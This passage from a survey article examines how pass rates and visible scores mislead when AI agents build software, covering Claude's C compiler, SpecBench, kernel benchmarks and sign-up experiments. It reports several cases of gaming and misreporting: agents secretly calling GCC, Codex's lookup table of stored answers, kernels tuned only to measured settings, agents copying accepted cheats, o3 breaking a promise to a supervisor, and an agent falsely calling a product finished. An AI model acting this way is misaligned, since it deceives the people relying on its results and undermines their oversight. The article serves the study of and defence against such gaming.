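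The count of `unsafe` blocks also makes the Rust version look worse than the Zig version only because Zig has no such label. Zig's compiler doesn't enforce Rust's memory rules anywhere, so the old code has no comparable count. Bun's audit estimates that about 9,300 of the blocks could become ordinary checked code and about 4,000 would have to stay `unsafe`.

An agent told to lower the number of unsafe blocks could easily game it by wrapping an unsafe operation in a function that looks safe. The audit rules this out by counting a block as fixed only if ordinary code can no longer cause a memory error through it. Some functions in the port already looked safe but weren't. According to *slopcoding at 90k github stars*, a user showed within a day of the merge that a basic function could read freed memory. The agents had copied a pattern that is valid in Zig but not in Rust. The audit's plan starts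 with repairing such functions, which doesn't change the number of unsafe blocks.

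## Test pass rates in Claude's C compiler

Bun's agents had an existing program to imitate and its tests to pass. Agents writing a new program usually have neither, but a C compiler is a partial exception because programmers have already written large test suites for the C language.

Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes an experiment that relied on such suites. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a C compiler from scratch in Rust, without internet access. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, then a new model, and worked for two weeks, using nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000 of tokens. The compiler had about 100,000 lines of code, could build a working copy of Linux for three kinds of processor, and passed 99 percent of the tests in most of the suites.

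### Failing tests as a list of tasks

The harness started a new session whenever the previous one ended, and it had no rule for stopping. One agent stopped its own loop by accidentally killing the program that ran it. No agent planned or supervised the work. Each picked its own next task, usually the most obvious remaining problem, and claimed it by adding a small text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to choose another.

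As long as the compiler failed hundreds of separate tests, each agent could work on a different failure, so nobody had to divide up the project as Cursor's planners did. The pass rate guided the work but never determined whether the run continued.

Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and their feedback, because agents will solve the wrong problem if the tests check for the wrong thing. He collected test suites, wrote scripts for building open-source programs, and added tests when he noticed the agents making a particular kind of mistake. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* quotes an X user who objected that an engineer had to keep redesigning the tests. This is a fair objection to the word "autonomous", although a person who only writes tests is still much less involved than one who reads the code.

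Left alone, the agents would also spend hours running tests without improving the compiler. Carlini gave them a fast mode, which ran a random sample of 1 or 10 percent of the tests. Each agent had a different sample, which stayed the same from one run to the next.

Suppose an agent runs a sample of 100 tests from a suite of 1,000, and 93 pass before a change and 95 after it. If the agent drew a new sample for each run, the difference could be due to which tests were drawn. With a fixed sample, the agent can see which tests its change repaired or broke.

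The agent can't see the results of the other 900 tests. The other agents' samples cover some of them but not all, so somebody still has to run the whole suite regularly. If 16 agents each draw 10 percent of the tests independently, about 19 percent of the tests are in no agent's sample, and that share rises to about 85 percent if each agent draws only 1 percent.

Carlini also kept the test output short, because thousands of lines of results would crowd out more useful information in the model's session. His harness printed a few lines at most and wrote the rest to a file. He recommends putting the word ERROR and the reason on the same line, so that an agent can find every failure with a simple search. He also recommends calculating the totals in advance.

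### After 99 percent

Once the compiler passed 99 percent of the tests, few failures remained to assign to the agents, and the pass rate could hardly rise further. Carlini then gave each agent a different open-source program to compile, such as the databases SQLite and Redis.

Compiling large real programs was a more demanding measure than passing test suites. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had also produced a compiler that could pass large test suites, but that compiler couldn't handle any large real program, so a high pass rate on small tests had already proved a poor guide to whether a compiler was useful.

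Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones. A pass rate may not show this, because a change that fixes five tests and breaks five others leaves the rate unchanged. Carlini set up a CI system with stricter rules to keep new commits from breaking working code.

Lin's team at Cursor had found that a strict rule for every commit brought its agents to a halt. Carlini found stricter rules useful, perhaps because he had far fewer agents and tightened the rules late, when most of the compiler already worked and a bad commit could break more of it.

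Carlini tried hard to fix several remaining limitations, but repairs and new features kept breaking other things, and he concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities. The share of changes that CI rejected might have been a good early sign of this, but he published no figures for it.

### Splitting the Linux kernel into smaller tests

The agents got stuck when they started compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. A test suite gives hundreds of separate results, but the kernel gave only one, because it either worked or it didn't. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the other agents' fixes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one.

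Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler that he could trust to compile the kernel correctly. A kernel consists of many files that are compiled one at a time, so different files can be compiled with different compilers. His new harness compiled most of the files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault was in the files that Claude's compiler had compiled.

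As an invented example, take a kernel of eight files in which Claude's compiler mistranslates files 3 and 6, because of two different bugs. If it compiles all eight files, the kernel doesn't start. Fixing the bug that affects file 3 makes no visible difference, because file 6 still stops the kernel from starting. With GCC's help, two agents can find the two bugs separately:

| Agent | Files compiled with Claude's compiler | Files compiled with GCC | Does the kernel start? | What the agent learns |
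|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | No | There is a fault among files 1 to 4 |
| A | 1, 2 | All others | Yes | The fault involves file 3 or 4 |
| A | 3 | All others | No | File 3 exposes a bug |
| B | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | No | There is a fault among files 5 to 8 |
| B | 5, 6 | All others | No | The fault involves file 5 or 6 |
| B | 6 | All others | No | File 6 exposes a bug |

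The agents no longer overwrite each other's work because they are fixing different bugs. The harness could also measure progress by counting the files that Claude's compiler translates correctly. In the example, this count rises from 6 to 7 after the first repair, while the whole-kernel test still fails. Carlini doesn't mention tracking this count, but his method makes it available.

Even when every file works on its own, the whole kernel can fail. Suppose Claude's compiler makes files 2 and 7 each 20 kilobytes larger than GCC does, and the kernel has only 30 kilobytes to spare. There is room for either file but not both. Carlini found pairs of files that worked separately but failed together. He used delta debugging, which repeatedly removes parts of a failing combination and checks whether the rest still fails.

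All of this depends on having a trusted program that already does the same job. GCC can serve as a reference for a C compiler, much as the Zig version of Bun did for the Rust version, but most new software has no existing equivalent.

### Programs a compiler should reject

Outsiders later ran the compiler on tests that Carlini hadn't chosen. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares agents' results on visible and hidden tests, included it as a case study. The compiler passed 97.8 percent of the 46 visible tests and 83.3 percent of the 299 hidden ones.

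Nearly all of the gap came from 61 invalid programs in the hidden tests, which a compiler should reject with an error message. Claude's compiler accepted most of them. One program passed three numbers to a function that takes two. Another declared the same variable twice, and a third stored text as a number.

The 14.5-point gap depends heavily on the mix of tests. The compiler passed more than 97 percent of the hidden tests that combined several language features in one valid program. Going by the published percentages, it failed about 50 tests in total, and at least 45 of these were probably invalid programs. Without the invalid programs, the gap would disappear. If half of the hidden tests had been invalid programs, the same compiler would have scored around 60 percent, and the gap would have been nearly 40 points.

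The labels "visible" and "hidden" are also misleading here. Carlini's agents never saw the 46 visible tests, but during development they had used GCC's "torture" suite, a collection of difficult C programs that supplied 150 of the hidden tests. The case study actually compares valid and invalid programs.

A suite of valid programs can't measure whether a compiler rejects invalid ones. According to the README for Anthropic's *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, each of the compiler's own end-to-end tests compiles a program, runs it and compares its output and exit code with the expected values, so these tests can't include a program that should fail to compile. Building Linux doesn't test rejection either, because the code of a released kernel is valid C.

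An agent could have deleted every check for invalid code without lowering the pass rate. Deleting them might have raised it, because a check that wrongly rejects a valid program makes a test fail.

Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) had reported the same weakness in February. The blogger, who has written commercial compilers and a detailed book on the C standard, tried the compiler on examples from the book. It handled many obscure features correctly but did almost no type checking. He suggests that the model's training data contributed to this, because most published source code compiles.

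Carlini could have measured this quite easily. Shape of Code points out that there is a free collection of tests for the 80 parts of the C standard that set out such restrictions. He could also have used GCC as the reference again, by giving both compilers the same invalid programs and counting how often Claude's compiler accepted one that GCC rejected.

### Whether to call it reward hacking

Zhao and colleagues call the gap reward hacking, a common term for gaming the measure an AI system is supposed to improve. They count any positive gap as a sign of it. The term clearly fits another "compiler" in their experiments, which looked up stored answers to the visible tests and couldn't compile anything else.

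It fits Claude's compiler much less well. As its pass rate rose, the compiler did get better at compiling valid programs, which is what those tests are meant to measure. But it lacked another ability that nobody had tested, so the pass rate came close to its final value before the task was done. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to the structure of the test suite.

If the term covered every untested omission, it would no longer distinguish an incomplete compiler from a fake one, and the two need different remedies. Adding invalid programs to the visible tests would probably have led Carlini's agents to write the missing checks, whereas an agent that stores answers would have stored a few more. The broader use still has some merit, because Carlini had asked for a compiler compatible with GCC, which rejects these programs, so the agents left out part of what he wanted.

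The case study also can't support the claim that reward hacking occurs even under "continuous human supervision". According to the README, a person supplied tests but never worked with Claude on debugging or code quality.

Carlini's own account contains a better example of gaming. On ordinary PC processors, Linux starts in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for this stage has to fit into 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes. The agents had their compiler call GCC for this part, which Carlini describes as cheating. The kernel started and the test passed, although GCC had compiled the 16-bit code. Removing GCC from the machine before the final test would have exposed this.

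### Random programs

The high pass rates on valid programs also made the compiler look more reliable than it was. A report on the project's GitHub page described tests with Csmith and YARPGen, two tools that generate random C programs. Claude's compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen. It reported no error in any of these cases, but the compiled programs behaved incorrectly.

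Csmith needs a second compiler for comparison. If a program behaves differently when built with each compiler, at least one of them compiled it incorrectly. YARPGen instead computes the correct result itself. The failure rates on these random programs aren't directly comparable with the 1 percent of suite tests that failed, because a single random program can be large and use many features.

John Regehr (2026), whose research group built both tools, then tried to repair the compiler. Whenever YARPGen found a mistranslated program, he reduced it to a few lines and had OpenAI's Codex agent fix the bug. Most of the bugs were in conversions between different kinds of whole numbers, such as treating an unsigned number as a signed one. After 11 fixes, he ran about 200,000 new programs from each tool overnight, and none exposed another mistranslation.

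The results reflect poorly on the original tests but fairly well on the compiler. Regehr had thought it quite possible that the agents had specialized the compiler so much for their tests that it could never handle C in general. After 11 repairs, though, it looked correct, at least on the parts of C that these tools cover. In *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles* (Regehr, 2026), he argues that the agents would have avoided such bugs if Carlini had given them the two tools during development. A generator can keep producing new test programs after a compiler passes everything in a fixed suite.

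### Speed and design

Carlini reports that Claude's compiler, even with all its optimizations on, produces less efficient code than GCC does with all optimizations off. He had made one agent responsible for the efficiency of the compiled code, but he doesn't describe any measure of speed that could have guided it.

Some of the compiler's optimization code has no effect. Shape of Code checked one standard optimization, which avoids calculating the same value twice. The compiler had code for it, but the machine code from a few small tests still repeated the calculations. Correctness tests can't detect this, because the program prints the same answer either way. Regehr suggests counting the instructions that a compiled program executes and comparing the count with that of GCC's unoptimized version. He admits he is guessing that the agents would have done much better with this feedback, but it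 would have been easy to try.

The design of the code is harder to measure. Lattner (2026), who has built widely used compilers, reviewed it in *The Claude C Compiler*. He was impressed that the agents had kept the structure coherent across the whole system, and called the result a "competent textbook implementation". But he thought several design choices suited the tests better than general use.

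One of Lattner's examples is the optimizer, which reads the compiler's finished assembly code back in as text. Compilers normally optimize an internal representation of the program, which is easier to analyze and change safely. Lattner also found that the parser, which reads the source code, recovers badly from errors, another weakness that tests made of valid programs would miss.

Lattner's most serious complaint was that the compiler didn't seem to read system headers, the files that tell a C program which functions the operating system provides. He thought its own code instead contained the details its tests needed, and he took this as a sign that it wouldn't work well beyond those tests.

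A bug report supports part of this. On some recent versions of Linux, the compiler couldn't compile a program that prints "hello world". figitaki (2026) explained in *Fix #1* that the compiler looked for certain headers only in the folders of GCC versions 10 to 14, and these systems had version 15 or later. So the compiler did read some system headers, but only from a fixed list of places. The agents' machines presumably had one of the listed versions, in which case none of their tests would have failed for this reason.

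More varied test machines would have caught that fault, but they wouldn't have shown that the optimizer was badly designed. Carlini asked one agent to critique the design as an experienced Rust programmer would and to improve it, but he still judged the code far below what an expert would write. Regehr knows of no good automatic check for a program's architecture, and he doubts existing metrics for how well a program divides into parts would help an agent. He recommends that a person specify the design at the start and direct any later restructuring.

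## Hidden tests in SpecBench

Zhao and colleagues checked Claude's compiler as a side study. They built SpecBench, published in May 2026, to measure how far the pass rate on tests an agent can run overstates the quality of its program. The benchmark uses a second set of tests that the agent never sees.

### Single features and combinations

SpecBench has 30 programming tasks. The smallest, a parser for the JSON data format, takes about 1,500 lines in the researchers' own version. The largest is an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. For each task, the agent gets a written specification, some starter code and an average of 59 visible tests. It writes code, runs the tests and revises until its budget runs out. The researchers then run the hidden tests, which average 93 per task.

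Most visible tests check one feature each, and the hidden tests combine those features. In the SQL database task, separate visible tests check whether a query can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A hidden test may do all three in one query. The specification already requires such combinations, and the researchers' own version passes both sets of tests, so the hidden tests add no new requirements and are possible to pass.

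The hidden-test gap is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones. One agent's database passed all the visible tests but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 points. The agent had written a separate routine for each kind of query, and the routines didn't share a record of which columns existed, so the grouping routine couldn't find a column that came from a joined table.

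The gap can't measure progress by itself, because a program that fails every test has a gap of zero. On the C compiler task, some agents got a gap of zero with compilers that didn't work. Anyone using the gap also needs the hidden pass rate.

### Larger programs, stronger models and longer searches

Zhao and colleagues ran about 2,000 experiments with OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code, and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent that they paired with several other models. Every model scored near the maximum on the visible tests, so those tests hardly distinguished the models, but hidden pass rates varied widely. Models that do better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden pass rates, though even the strongest models had a gap.

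The gap also grew with task size, measured in lines of the researchers' own version. The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

This trend is loose, with size accounting for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The group of largest tasks has just eight, including a compiler and a JavaScript engine, which are hard for reasons other than their length. Some hidden suites are also very small. The SQL database has 11 hidden tests, so each failure adds nine points to the gap.

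Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap, as they would have if agents wrote brittle code at first and tidied it up later. The typical gap never reached zero, and the worst gaps often grew during the search. With Codex and Claude Code, the typical gap started fairly small and increased in the later steps.

The main models tested, GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, are no longer new. Since stronger models had smaller gaps, current models may have smaller gaps on these 30 tasks. But people also give stronger models larger tasks, where the gaps were largest.

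### The lookup table that beat a real compiler

On the C compiler task, Codex wrote a real 7,900-line compiler. Later in the same run, it wrote a fake compiler consisting of a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests.

| | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real compiler | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Lookup table | 97% | 0% | 97 points |

The search procedure, AIDE, keeps several versions of a program and compares them by their visible pass rates. It chose the lookup table.

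This is a serious problem for any harness that keeps the best version so far. The rule works well when an agent breaks something by accident, because the harness can go back to the version that worked. But once an agent has gamed the tests, the harness keeps the gamed version. A real compiler that passes 53 percent of the visible tests can't replace the table until it passes more than 97 percent. A harness that stops after several rounds without a new best would probably stop before then and restore the table.

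Choosing the version with the smallest gap wouldn't solve this, because a compiler that fails everything would win.

But the alternatives to keeping the best version weren't clearly better, and the visible score was misleading with every method. Zhao and colleagues compared AIDE with a method that always continues from the latest version and one that continues from the best so far. Keeping the best gave the largest gap with Codex, while AIDE gave the largest with OpenCode. Claude Code had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points with all three methods.

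Keeping the best score also rewards luck. *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks for agents, describes an agent that was writing a program to play NetHack. The agent submitted 311 times and made its results more variable, which improved its chances of an unusually good one. Its best score was 1,501, but its average was 484. A harness can guard against this by running each new best several more times, with different random numbers, before accepting it.

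Using one set of tests to guide the search and another to choose the final version also helps. *AIRA_2* (2026), a study of agents that do machine-learning research, cites experiments on past data-science competitions. Choosing the final entry by its hidden test score, instead of the score that guided the search, raised the agent's medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. A real competitor can't see the hidden test scores, but a harness could set aside a third set of tests just for this choice.

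### Poor design or cheating?

When Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. Many more programs had features that worked separately but failed when combined, or didn't handle unusual cases. A skeptic could therefore say that SpecBench mostly measures poor design.

Simple arithmetic supports the skeptic. Suppose each feature of a program works 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. A test of one feature then passes 95 percent of the time, but a test that combines four features passes only about 81 percent of the time (0.95⁴), a gap of 14 points without any gaming. With eight features, the gap is 29 points. If the hidden tests for larger programs combine more features, this alone would make the gap grow with program size.

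As with Claude's compiler, "reward hacking" is a poor name for most of these gaps. In either case, the gap shows that a user who sees nearly all the visible tests pass will overestimate the program, but it doesn't show which fault the program has. SpecBench's hidden tests are both unfamiliar and harder than the visible ones, so its gap mixes the two faults. Hidden tests of single features would help separate them, because the lookup table would fail such tests and the badly designed database would mostly pass.

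If agents design badly only because no visible test requires a good design, showing them tests of combinations should help. Zhao and colleagues tried this on several tasks and kept the hidden tests the same. On the SQL database, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. If the visible pass rate stayed near 100 percent, failures on the 11 hidden tests fell from about four to about one.

On the C compiler, however, the extra tests widened the gap by 25 points. The researchers think the agent struggled to satisfy conflicting demands on code whose parts depended heavily on each other. On several other tasks, the gap barely changed. The researchers conclude that more visible tests help when an agent can do the work but lacks feedback, and can widen the gap when the combinations tested are too hard for it.

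### Scores with no upper limit

A pass rate can't exceed 100 percent. Zhao and colleagues also looked at scores that can keep improving, such as speed, in an earlier study that they include as an appendix.

The researchers used 43 tasks from Kernel-Bench. A GPU kernel is a short program that performs one calculation on a graphics processor. The agents had 100 steps to make each kernel faster and could see how fast it ran by itself. The researchers then used each kernel in a full training run of a model and measured whether training got faster. In 73.8 percent of cases, the kernel ran faster by itself but training did not get faster.

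The researchers also used ten problems from ALE-Bench, on tasks such as scheduling and packing. The agents saw their scores on a limited set of examples, while the researchers scored them on the full set. In 46.8 percent of the runs, scores improved only on the examples the agents could see.

More steps made the kernel results less trustworthy. After 10 steps, the share of tasks with a visible gain was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with a real gain, and after 100 steps it was 57.8 points higher. The researchers suggest that agents find most of the real gains early, and that later steps increasingly improve only the visible score. A stall rule wouldn't detect this, because each new best visible score resets its counter.

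The 73.8 percent figure probably overstates the amount of gaming. If a kernel accounts for 1 percent of the training time, doubling its speed saves half a percent, which ordinary variation between runs could hide. The study would count that as reward hacking even though the kernel is faster.

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, looked at why each such failure happened. He had three models speed up kernels in 22 tasks, using a loop that kept a new version only if it scored higher than the current one. The models improved the visible score by at least 5 percent in 53 cases. In 16 of these, or 30 percent, the gain didn't carry over to a setting that the loop had never measured:

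- Nine kernels were tuned to the measured settings at the expense of others.
- Three used a method that suited only the measured data or sizes.
- Two gave wrong answers in the unmeasured setting.
- Two were real improvements, but the original kernel was already close to the hardware's limit in the unmeasured setting.

One kernel in the first group ran about eight times as fast as the original in the measured settings but 10 percent slower than the original in the unmeasured one. Nobody had told the models to game the score. The loop kept whatever scored best, and the score didn't penalize a kernel for being slow in other settings. Gallego's 30 percent isn't comparable to the 73.8 percent, because he tested the same kernel in a new setting and didn't measure the training of a whole model.

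Zhao and colleagues also had agents review their own runs for signs of gaming. With a 15 percent chance of a review after each step, the rate of reward hacking on the kernel tasks fell from 78.5 to 61.5 percent, but it didn't fall with a 10 or 20 percent chance. It's hard to see why 15 percent would work when 10 and 20 didn't, so part of the drop may be luck. A review after every new best result lowered the rate to 59.1 percent on the kernel tasks but raised it from 44.1 to 64.8 percent on ALE-Bench.

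*BAITBENCH* (2026) similarly asked agents to reflect on whether their results were valid, using machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts. This didn't consistently reduce reward hacking either, though the comparison was small. A separate judge may do better, since Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that a judging model caught clear cases well and that hidden tests added little.

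### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that read each other's work can also pick up each other's ways of gaming a test. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems from *ImpossibleBench* (2025), in which one of the visible tests is wrong, so a correct program always fails it. The agents were instructed not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task as specified.

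When agents worked alone, 7 percent broke the rule. In teams, agents could open a shared record of each other's code, and the harness marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw cheating code marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the code of six neighbors. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

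Catching a cheat only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Even a rejected cheat shows how to pass the test. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread. A warning from an honest teammate helped a lot if it came before the harness accepted the cheat, and much less afterward.

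These experiments put unusual pressure on the agents, because an honest agent could never pass. Most of them also used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The habit also didn't always last, since none of the agents in the large networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem.

The finding still matters for a single agent that works over many sessions, because each session starts from whatever the harness accepted last. When Vaid presented the accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents cheated.

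Giving an agent a way to stop can reduce cheating. In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of problems fell from 54 to 9 percent when it could flag a faulty task for a person and end the run. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. Vaid's agents could also stop and explain, but most of those that saw a cheat accepted still cheated. This option therefore isn't enough by itself to prevent cheating.

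### Training that teaches models to please their grader

Reinforcement learning may give models a more general habit of seeking a high score from whatever grades them. The rewards in this training often come from a grader, a program that scores the model's answers. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that does what they want behaves the same way as one that seeks a high score.

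Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, before any safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other on documents in which these preferences are reversed.

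Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool on a coding task that they couldn't finish without it. A late version of o3 broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The later version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

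OpenAI didn't release these versions, and the increase over training was smaller and less certain on two of the four main coding tests. But a model with this habit could also try to work out what the hidden tests check. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, an independent testing organization, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests.

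### How hidden tests wear out

Hidden tests lose their value once their results influence the work, even if the agent never sees the tests. *EdgeBench* describes an extreme case in which an agent received its exact error on every hidden example and reconstructed the answers over more than 400 submissions. The benchmark's designers responded by giving less detailed feedback and limiting the number of submissions.

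An agent can overfit to a hidden test without trying to. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to predict a model's score on 107 computer tasks from its results on 32 of them. After each attempt, it learned only how large its error was on six known models. Over 34 attempts, this error fell from 2.43 to 0.01 percentage points. On a seventh model, whose results the agent never received, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

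Feedback can also shift an agent's work toward the parts that the tests cover. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to rebuild a web table as a library for other programmers to reuse. The 222 hidden tests checked the work by operating a demonstration page. In six runs without access to the tests, the agents built real but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of the tests.

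In twelve other runs, the agents could run the tests and see the name and result of each, but not its code. The agents in eleven of these runs used the tests, and all eleven passed 221 or 222 of them. In four of the eleven, the library provided the functions being tested, so the feedback did help. In the other seven, the agent had built at least one major function directly into the demonstration page, and the library's version was unused or missing. When the researchers switched off the library's code for resizing columns in one of these seven, all 29 resizing tests still passed. One agent reported that the product was finished although its code contained no library.

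These tests were accurate, and the programs did what they checked. They just couldn't check whether the library was responsible.

#### How much feedback is too much?

Organizers of machine-learning competitions have long had this problem, because contestants submit repeatedly against the same hidden data. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed a leaderboard that releases a new score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best. Contestants then learn less about the hidden data from each submission, so it remains a valid test for longer.

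In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) told research agents only whether each new model beat the best so far. On eight datasets, the agents did as well as they did with full scores, and they showed no overfitting in either case. They clearly overfit only when the researchers gave them direct access to the hidden data and told them to maximize the score by any means.

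The yes-or-no method also comes with a mathematical guarantee. With n hidden examples, the measured score differs from the true one by at most

√(ln(2N/δ) / 2n),

except with probability δ. N is the number of different sequences of answers that the agent could have received by that point. Suppose it has made 50 submissions, seven of which were improvements. The first always counts as an improvement, so the other six could fall anywhere among the remaining 49, which gives about 14 million possibilities.

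With 5,000 examples and a 5 percent chance of error spread evenly over the seven improvements, the margin is 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and at most 4.7 at the seventh. The margin grows slowly because N is inside a logarithm.

Program tests are much scarcer, and SpecBench's suites average 93. For a suite of that size, the same formula gives a margin of 17 points at the first improvement and 34 at the seventh, assuming the tests are a random sample of what users do. Actual errors are usually much smaller than such limits, and were below 2 points in the five classification tasks that Bertran and colleagues checked. Still, a suite this small can't guarantee much after repeated use.

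Reporting several scores at once is riskier than reporting one. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) calculated how large a hidden test set has to be in the worst case. The required size grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions if each receives one score, but with the square root if each receives enough separate scores. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by ten. They leave open how often this problem arises in ordinary development, and cite a review of more than a hundred competitions that found little serious overfitting.

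This is a good reason for designers of an agent's harness not to report every hidden test separately, and to be careful about what the specification reveals. In three of Gallego's tasks, the specification accidentally disclosed the hidden setting, and some models wrote kernels with code specifically for it, which passed the final check. When he removed the disclosure and reran the tasks, the models no longer wrote that code.

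The safest approach is to give no feedback. *SoL-Pi* (2026), a project in which agents looked for ways to make a harness cheaper to run, fixed its acceptance rule in advance and used *EdgeBench* only after the search was over. The researchers rejected any candidate that failed this check and did not try to improve it further. This can waste a long run, but repairing the candidate and testing it again would have made the benchmark part of the search.

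Vaid recommends that a harness mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. That would keep many cheats from being marked as accepted in the shared record, but every verdict gives the agents some information about the hidden tests. The harness therefore needs a second hidden suite to run once, at the end.

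## User sign-ups as a measure of a web page's improvement

Hidden tests work because someone can decide in advance what a correct program does, but a sign-up page has no correct version. A new headline helps if it gets more visitors to sign up, and an agent can't find that out by reading its own files.

Park and Choi describe a consumer web service where an agent worked for about six weeks and judged its own cycles. A cycle counted as a success if it produced a new way of analyzing the problem. The agent accepted all 57 cycles that it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero. It noticed that nothing was improving, but writing about this also counted as a new analysis. Park and Choi use the term "progress mirage" for a loop whose own records show steady progress while nothing outside them improves.

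Once a separate program began evaluating the cycles by real outcomes, the agent switched from writing analyses to releasing changes. This is a single anonymous case with nothing to compare it to, so Park and Choi also ran a controlled experiment with simulated visitors.

### Keeping the agent away from the visitors

In the experiment, an agent tried to get as many sign-ups as possible by editing a small website with a landing page, a series of sign-up steps and some marketing text. After each change, a simulator measured four features of the site: whether the page had a clear prompt to sign up, how much data it had to load, how many steps signing up took and how long the text was. The simulator used these to calculate the probability that a visitor would sign up, then applied that probability to a fixed group of simulated visitors. The agent wasn't told which features counted.

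Within a run, every version of the site had the same visitors with the same random numbers, so any difference in the count came from changes to the site, not from luck.

The agent and the simulator ran in separate containers, which behave much like separate computers, and their networks were not connected. The simulator could read the website's files but not change them, and it kept the sign-up counts in its own container. If the agent wrote that sign-ups had risen, that claim did not affect the count.

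Park and Choi tested this isolation before every run. First, the computer in charge of the experiment had to fetch a secret piece of text from the simulator, which proved that the simulator was running. Then the agent's container had to fail to fetch the text, even with the simulator's exact network address, and fail to find the sign-up records among its own files. After every change, a program searched the agent's output and files for the secret text and would have stopped the experiment if the text had turned up, but it never did.

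These checks cover the network and the file system, but they don't rule out every trick. Park and Choi mention that an agent might plant a misleading link in the folder that the simulator reads.

### Three ways to decide whether a change stays

Each run had six cycles. In each cycle, the agent made a change and a gate accepted or rejected it. After a rejection, the harness restored the last accepted version and gave the agent the reason. Park and Choi kept the agent the same and compared three gates:

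- **The agent's own claim.** The harness accepted any change that the agent had actually made and had given a reason for.
- **A stronger model.** This transcript judge read the complete files, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts, but never saw the sign-up count. Its instructions were to demand evidence and reject by default. They also warned that attractive additions can make a page heavier and drive visitors away.
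- **The measured sign-ups.** The harness accepted a change only if the count rose.

Across three runs for each gate, the agent called all 54 of its changes improvements. By coincidence, the share that weren't, 56 percent, was the same under each gate, so the published percentages translate into these numbers:

| Gate | Changes accepted, of 18 | Accepted without a gain, of 10 | Improvements rejected, of 8 | Highest sign-ups of accepted versions (average) | Final sign-ups (average) |
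|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own claim | 18 | 10 | 0 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger model | 9 | 4 | 3 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measured sign-ups | 8 | 0 | 0 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The average starting count was 33.3, so the site improved a lot under every gate. The original page had obvious faults, and the agent made a real improvement in the first cycle of every run.

The stronger model rejected 37.5 percent of the real improvements, and 44 percent of the changes it accepted were regressions. It was right about 11 of 18 changes, while guessing would get about nine right on average. Park and Choi write that its verdicts were effectively unrelated to whether sign-ups rose. It did slightly better than that, since it rejected six of the ten changes that brought no gain, but with so few changes the difference from guessing could easily be luck.

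The model accepted changes that reduced sign-ups, for reasons that sounded sensible. It accepted a decorated banner with a list of benefits as a clean change that would make signing up easier, and sign-ups fell by 23. It also accepted a short passage of "social proof", which tells visitors that other people use the product, and sign-ups fell by 10. The model could work out how heavy a page was, but not how much the weight mattered to these visitors.

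### One run, cycle by cycle

The problem is easiest to see in the first run that relied on the agent's own claims:

| Cycle | What the agent changed | Sign-ups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 33 | |
| 1 | Removed two early steps from the sign-up process | 47 | +14 |
| 2 | Rewrote the landing page, with a headline about the benefits and a clear prompt to sign up | 95 | +48 |
| 3 | Removed a verification step | 104 | +9 |
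| 4 | Added social proof above the prompt | 98 | −6 |
| 5 | Added an email field to the landing page | 97 | −1 |
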